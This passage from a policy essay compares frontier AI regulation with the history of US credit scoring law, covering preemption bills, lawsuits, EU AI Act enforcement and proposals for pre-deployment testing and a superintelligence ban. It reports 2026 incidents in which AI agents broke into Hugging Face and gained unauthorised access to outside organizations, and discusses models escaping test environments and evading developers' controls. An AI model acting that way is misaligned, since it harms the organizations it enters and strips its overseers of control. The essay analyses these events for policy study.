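The next proposal looked much more like the 2003 amendments to the FCRA, which gave the industry a permanent bar on many state laws and gave consumers free reports and access to scores. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft in June 2026. According to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*, large developers would have to address and disclose "catastrophic" risks, and in exchange states could not make or enforce laws "targeting the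 development of AI models" for three years. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026) notes that the draft came soon after the Illinois legislature voted for its own frontier bill.

Firms that face several state laws want one federal rule, and each new state law makes them willing to give up more to get it. Illinois modeled its AI act on those of California and New York. Governor JB Pritzker, who signed it on July 6, complained that Congress and the president had been "unwilling" to pass something similar (Dougherty 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

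The sponsors then rewrote their draft as the FRONTIER Act. It would set one national standard with duties that depend on the developer's size, including independent audits and incident reports, according to a release on Capitol Releases. Seven weeks of comments led the sponsors to narrow the preemption and sharpen the audit provisions, according to another release there. Public Knowledge, a digital rights group that had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new bill. AVERI, which promotes audits of frontier AI, praised it in a statement on Capitol Releases but wanted further changes.

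According to PRIA, an automated service that summarizes bills, the preemption would cover only transparency about catastrophic risk, audits, and incident reporting. States could still enforce general laws. If the summary is right, families suing over a chatbot would keep their claims, but no state could improve on the federal audit. Federal law placed a similar limit on California's credit score law in 2003.

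The history of credit scoring doesn't fit AI perfectly. California passed its frontier law in September 2025, ten months before the break-in at Hugging Face, more in response to forecasts than to visible trouble. The FRONTIER Act is broader than most credit amendments, since it would create a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The White House has asked for preemption that would also shield developers from lawsuits, which would favor the industry over the states more than the credit amendments did.

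There is perhaps a 60 percent chance that Congress will pass a law aimed at frontier AI by the end of 2031, and an 80 percent chance that such a law would combine new duties for developers with preemption of state law. The chance of both is therefore slightly less than even (0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48). The prediction that duties and preemption will be combined would be wrong if Congress passed a law with only one of them, and untested if it passed no law.

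A bar on state laws that expires could give consumer groups bargaining power, as it did in 2003, when the bar on state credit laws was about to lapse. The three-year limit in the June draft could have had a similar effect.

### People sue over harm they can see and prove

To bring a lawsuit, someone has to know about a harm, connect it to a defendant, and expect to recover more than the case costs. People who were refused credit sometimes won cases over letters they could show in court, but apparently never over the effects of a scorecard.

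The suits against frontier developers so far fit this pattern well. They concern deaths, a break-in with a known victim, and marketing claims that anyone can read. A model that gave slightly worse medical advice to people who write in Spanish, or slightly lower-paid job offers to women, might do more total harm than any of these. No single user would know, because each sees only their own answers.

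Akinwumi and colleagues argued that outsiders lack the resources and access to police every lender's credit models. A lawyer told Black and colleagues that one lender searched for less discriminatory models and documented the search mainly to avoid a bad examination, and worried less about being sued. AI developers have no such examiners, so if private suits don't address harm spread across many people, probably nobody will.

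Disclosure rules are also hard for private plaintiffs to enforce. In theory, plaintiffs can enforce California's training data statute through the state's Unfair Competition Law, but that law requires them to have lost money or property, and a missing training data summary rarely causes such a loss. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* expects plaintiffs to bring copyright or privacy claims instead.

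Copyright is also the best counterexample. In September 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to writers and publishers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, or about $3,000 for each of roughly half a million works. The harm was spread across a huge group, most of whom could not have shown a loss worth suing over. But copyright law, unlike ECOA, normally guarantees at least $750 for each infringed work, and the downloaded files showed whose books the company had taken.

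The lawsuit against Workday is a harder case for the prediction. In May 2025 the judge allowed applicants aged 40 and over to join a single suit claiming that the company's software disadvantages older people. The alleged harm is statistical, and the suit is going forward under an employment law that clearly allows claims about effects.

Harm spread across many people will therefore seldom reach a court unless a statute sets a sum for each victim or plainly permits claims based on statistics. This qualified prediction is about 75 percent likely to hold. Evidence against it would be several judgments or large settlements by 2031, under laws without either provision, over small losses to many users or over error rates that differed between groups.

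## Where does the comparison with credit scoring fail?

The six predictions assume that frontier AI resembles credit scoring in the ways that mattered to regulators and courts. It differs in several of those ways, and each difference weakens some predictions more than others. The choice of credit scoring as the precedent is also open to objection.

### Checking a model that has no single use

Regulation B could require a scoring system to be sound because a lender can check whether it is, by comparing the number of accounts that went bad at each score with the number the scorecard predicted.

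A frontier model has no single outcome, such as loan repayment, to compare with a forecast. Its developer can measure how well it answers tax questions but can infer little from that about how it will behave with access to a company's servers. Rare disasters are even harder to test for. If a model fails with probability *p* in each test, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below *p*, a developer therefore needs about 3/*p* tests without a failure. Showing with that confidence that an agent escapes in fewer than one run in a million takes about three million runs without an escape, and those runs have to resemble whatever people will later ask the agent to do.

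Regulation B required a scorecard to be sound only for the lender using it. Similarly, an employer that uses a frontier model to rank job applicants has a definite use and can compare the rankings with what happened later. This kind of check works for most deployers, but not for a model that a developer is running on its own computers before anyone has chosen a use for it.

Because the outcome is missing, regulators have little to check except whether a developer followed its procedure, so "sound" is more likely to mean that it did. The prediction about standard forms is also weaker, because lenders reused wording to explain thousands of refusals, whereas a developer might revise its safety framework once or twice a year and has time to describe each change. The developer still has a reason to write little, because a plaintiff can quote every extra promise.

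### Software that acts

A credit scorecard takes no action by itself. It gives the same application the same 74 points every time, and the lender has decided in advance what happens to applicants below 80. An AI agent, by contrast, chooses its own steps. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, describes two incidents from the summer of 2026. In one, OpenAI's software broke into Hugging Face, and in the other, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations.

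Fair Isaac stayed outside ECOA because a lender always made the decision about the applicant. In these incidents, no business stood between OpenAI or Anthropic and the organizations their models entered. The prediction that a model's builder will be hard for the law to reach concerns developers that supply other businesses, so the incidents don't contradict it. They do make it less important, because whether a developer must answer for its customers matters less if the worst harm comes from agents that developers run themselves.

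One possible reply is that consumer law regulated the lender, not the scorecard. A lender that rejects someone by scorecard, with no human involved, still owes that person reasons. By the same principle, a company could be responsible when it lets software act for it. This principle suits rules that don't depend on intent, such as the ban on unfair practices, but suits computer-intrusion law much less well. Another difference is that the lender knew what its scorecard would do with 74 points, while OpenAI learned of the attack from the victim, according to California's complaint.

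### Harm that money can't repair

A wrongly refused borrower can often get another loan, and a court can award money for the difference. Proposals on frontier AI deal with much larger losses. Anthropic's draft bill, as summarized in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls.

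The threat of a lawsuit deters a company only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a developer could spend $1 billion to prevent an accident that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening and would cost the public $2 trillion. The expected loss is $2 billion, so under Judge Hand's formula the developer is careless if it skips the precaution. But if the developer has only $400 billion to lose, its own expected loss is $400 million, and skipping the precaution saves it money. Economists call such a company judgment-proof. The example also leaves out deaths, which payment can't reverse.

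This makes it less useful to predict that people will sue over harm they can see and prove. That prediction may well come true, since victims of a large disaster could easily see the harm, but lawsuits after the disaster wouldn't show that the law was working.

Credit harm was less repairable than it looks, however, since borrowers who had unknowingly overpaid got no refund when the law changed. It also wasn't always limited to individual borrowers. Mortgage lending failed suddenly and widely in 2007 and 2008, when many lenders had relied on the same few scores and the same hopes about house prices. Scores were a small part of that failure. Still, even in credit, Congress responded to a catastrophe by passing a new law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and creating a new agency, the CFPB, rather than relying on ECOA and the FCRA alone.

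A better defense of the comparison is that most AI harm so far is of the ordinary kind. The hiring cases and the claims about misleading advertising involve identifiable defendants and sums that a large company can pay. The chatbot deaths are irreversible, but tort law has long handled individual deaths. The history of credit scoring seems a reasonable guide for all of these cases.

### Seven years and twelve doublings

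According to Noahpinion's *Should we pace AI self improvement*, the software tasks AI can complete, measured by how long they take people, have been doubling in length about every seven months. The Federal Reserve Board needed seven years to settle that the reasons a lender gives must match the factors it scored. At that pace, task length would double twelve times in seven years, from an hour to about two years of full-time work.

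Long-range projections of AI progress are unreliable, and they could underestimate its speed. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) cites an estimate from METR, a nonprofit evaluator, that Anthropic's models were recently improving on well-specified tasks at about twice their earlier rate. METR attributed most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, compares legislators to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

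The speed of AI development matters most for the prediction that officials will withdraw their predecessors' guidance. They probably still will, but some of the guidance will be obsolete by then. The speed also makes the credit timetable a poor basis for predicting dates. If a question about AI took as long to settle as the one about reasons did for credit scoring, it would still be open in 2031, when the period covered by the predictions ends.

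However, the pace of the technology doesn't explain much of the delay in credit law. Officials moved mainly when applicants or lenders pressed them, and similar pressure exists now. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, and by August 1 the European Commission was discussing agent hacks with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* (2026). The FTC's subpoenas and California's suit followed by mid-November. But opening a case is much quicker than deciding one, and the suit could easily run for years.

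### One case, chosen because it worked

Credit scoring is one technology, mostly in one country, and it is an attractive precedent because general statutes did absorb it. Anyone who studies only such technologies will conclude that general law is enough. A fair estimate of how often it is enough would also have to count technologies such as medicines and aircraft, for which legislators gave up on general law and required approval before use.

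The American drug law of 1906 punished false labels but did not require tests before sale. In 1937 a company sold a liquid antibiotic dissolved in diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died, many of them children. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the product only because its label said "elixir", which implied that it contained alcohol when it did not. This use of a general rule was about as strained as any in the credit record.

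Congress responded in 1938 by requiring drug makers to file evidence of safety before sale. If the FDA raised no objection within 60 days, the drug could go on the market. Then thalidomide, a sedative, caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. In 1962 Congress reversed the default, so a new drug stays off the market until the agency approves it, and the maker must also show that it works.

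Aviation came under federal certification sooner. In 1926, 23 years after the Wright brothers' first flight, Congress required it for commercial aircraft and their pilots. Much of the industry had asked for this because fear of flying kept people from buying tickets.

A bad drug or aircraft can kill people, sometimes many at once, and customers can't judge the danger beforehand. In both respects, the gravest AI risks look more like those of medicine than those of credit. But a drug trial tests a specific treatment against a measurable result, and a frontier model is too general to have an equivalent of either. Its generality therefore weakens the comparison with drugs at least as much as the comparison with credit scorecards.

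Relying on a single case weakens some predictions more than others. The prediction that firms will dispute coverage doesn't depend on the history of credit scoring, because firms do this in many fields, where winning on coverage ends the case. The prediction that Congress will trade new duties for preemption deserves the most doubt, because it depends heavily on the bargain of 2003, which involved one industry and one expiring deadline. It is also generous to say that the law absorbed scoring at all, since the effects test is still unsettled after fifty years.

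### Does a purpose-built law avoid coverage disputes?

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is the obvious test. It has rules written for developers of general-purpose models, and it requires those with the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these rules since August 2, 2026.

There is little doubt that the EU's AI Act covers companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, whereas Europeans waited until 2023 to learn whether SCHUFA's credit scoring counted as a decision. The dispute is now about what the companies were doing when the lab incidents occurred. According to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the incidents raise the question of whether the Act covers models that escape a testing environment.

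Constantin reports that lawyers told Euronews the Act's research exemption covers such testing. The Act excludes research, testing and development done before a developer puts a model on the market or into service. If the lawyers are right, the Commission could penalize OpenAI for a weak safeguard in ChatGPT but not for losing control of an unreleased model, which may be more dangerous.

The Commission could argue that the exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, and that Hugging Face's servers count as such conditions. But the Act's term refers to a planned trial outside the laboratory, and OpenAI meant its agents to stay inside. The Commission's own guidelines may support a better argument, because they treat a model's life as beginning with its main training run. If the duty to manage risk covers that whole life, a developer could not release a model in September and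 disclaim responsibility for what it did in July. This argument still depends on the model eventually reaching the market.

Meanwhile, the Commission judged the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered insufficient and sent both companies formal requests for information, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). The requests cover security, outside evaluation and how the companies monitor the use of their models. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, reported on December 6 that formal investigations could open that month and could lead to fines of up to 3 percent of yearly sales.

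The first enforcement dispute under a law written for AI developers is about what the law covers, as the history of credit scoring law would suggest. Legislators included the exemption deliberately, to protect research. They seem to have assumed that a model does harm by reaching the public through the market. Congress made a similar assumption in 1970 when it defined a credit file by what a bureau "retained".

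### The case for existing law

People who would rely mainly on general law object to punishing harm that has not happened. Reason criticizes a bill to ban superintelligence for targeting systems "for what they could do rather than the harm they have done". Dickinson's and Leamer's arguments for relying on general law rest on the same objection.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plans "regulatory capture". *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him on the expense: "These are fixed costs that big labs can absorb". Sacks also thinks the rules would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His objection is serious for rules that cover every model, but weaker for rules that cover only frontier models.

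Few of these critics want to rely on existing law alone. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) calls a patchwork of regulation "costly, confusing, and self-defeating" and proposes "a unifying, preemptive statute", which Congress would still have to write.

The case for relying on existing law is strongest when it comes with money for enforcement. In credit, examiners had three hours per bank and applicants couldn't see the scorecard, so much of what went wrong had little to do with the wording of statutes. Better-funded agencies with access to companies' records could deal with most AI harms under laws already in force.

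Existing law does less to address catastrophes. Developers can slow down without Washington's permission, as David Sacks points out (Bolt, 2026, *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff*). VandeHei and Allen note that Anthropic has delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks. But a developer that slows down alone may lose its lead to one that doesn't. Amodei replies, "The only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law."

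### Rules before deployment

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and audits, evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that builds better AI, and a way to pace the frontier as a whole. He rejected a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

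Parekh (2026) describes the proposals in *AI: Pacing 2.0*, an account of the essay for investors. Developers would have to assess a frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, which would close the gap the lawyers see in the EU's AI Act. Government agencies, or testers they license, could block a training run as well as a release. Amodei would rather base limits on a model's capabilities than on computing power, so a developer with good safeguards could go further. The speed limit would be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model could help develop the next one. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself.

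The evaluators would work much like bank examiners, with an employee's access. This idea has the best support of any of Amodei's in the history of credit scoring, because examiners' visits made lenders test their models when lawsuits didn't. That history also shows that a new administration can quickly stop the visits.

Credit law never gave the government the power to refuse approval. How much that power matters depends on what happens when the regulator runs out of time. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticizes a framework that requires a test by CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI center, before release. The center could not block a model, and a developer could release it if the center missed the deadline. This is close to the 1938 drug law but slightly weaker, since the FDA could object.

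| Rule | Before use | If the regulator does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Scorecard with an age item, 1977 | Lender validates its own card | Lender uses the card |
| New drug, 1938 | Maker files evidence of safety | Drug goes on sale after 60 days |
| New drug, since 1962 | Maker shows that the drug is safe and works | Drug stays off the market |
| Framework the Institute reviewed, 2026 | Federal center tests the model | Developer releases the model |
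| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | Registered evaluators test the developer and its models periodically | Model stays available |

Anthropic's draft is milder than the essay its chief executive published six weeks later. Under the draft, developers could pay their own evaluators, as long as payment didn't depend on the results, and the government could act only against an imminent risk. Parekh reads the essay as allowing an agency to stop training even when no risk is imminent.

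The two also differ on preemption. The draft would displace some state AI laws, according to Bot Mutiny, while Amodei now says that a federal law should mostly be a floor on which states can build. He also thinks that complying with it should not protect a company from lawsuits. If other developers agreed, the prediction that Congress will trade duties for preemption would be much weaker, because the industry would no longer be asking for preemption. One chief executive's essay is weak evidence that they do agree. Parekh notes that OpenAI's leaders proposed shared limits on how capable AI becomes on the same day, but named no government enforcer.

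### A ban

In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill that goes much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would ban developing any system that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Advanced AI development would pause until a new cabinet department had rules in place. Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies a "corporate death penalty".

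The argument for a ban is that if one accident could be irreversible, neither a lawsuit nor an approval process that sometimes fails is good enough. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports support from employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, one of whom considers an existential catastrophe the most likely outcome of the current path.

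Congress forbade lenders to score race or sex, and an examiner could check by looking for those items on the scorecard. The AI bill has no test that simple. It also bans "precursor" traits, meaning anything that "could lead to" superintelligence, and the first on its list is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. *Reason* points out that the sponsors' press release describes current models as able to automate research. By that description the bill would outlaw systems already in use, and its criminal penalties extend to reckless violations. Supporters might answer that this is the point of a pause, but then disputes over which systems the law covers would start the day it took effect.

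Casar has also suggested a narrower bill against AI that improves itself. The current bill mentions this once, as "recursive self-improvement", and doesn't define it. Amodei's waiting period deals with the same conduct and would be easier to enforce, since an evaluator can check two dates. But someone would still have to decide what counts as using a model to develop the next one, at companies where AI already writes most of the code.

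The bill had poor chances in the Republican Congress that received it. Democrats take control of both houses in January 2027, which improves the odds of some federal AI law, but a ban would still need the signature of a president who has resisted far milder rules.
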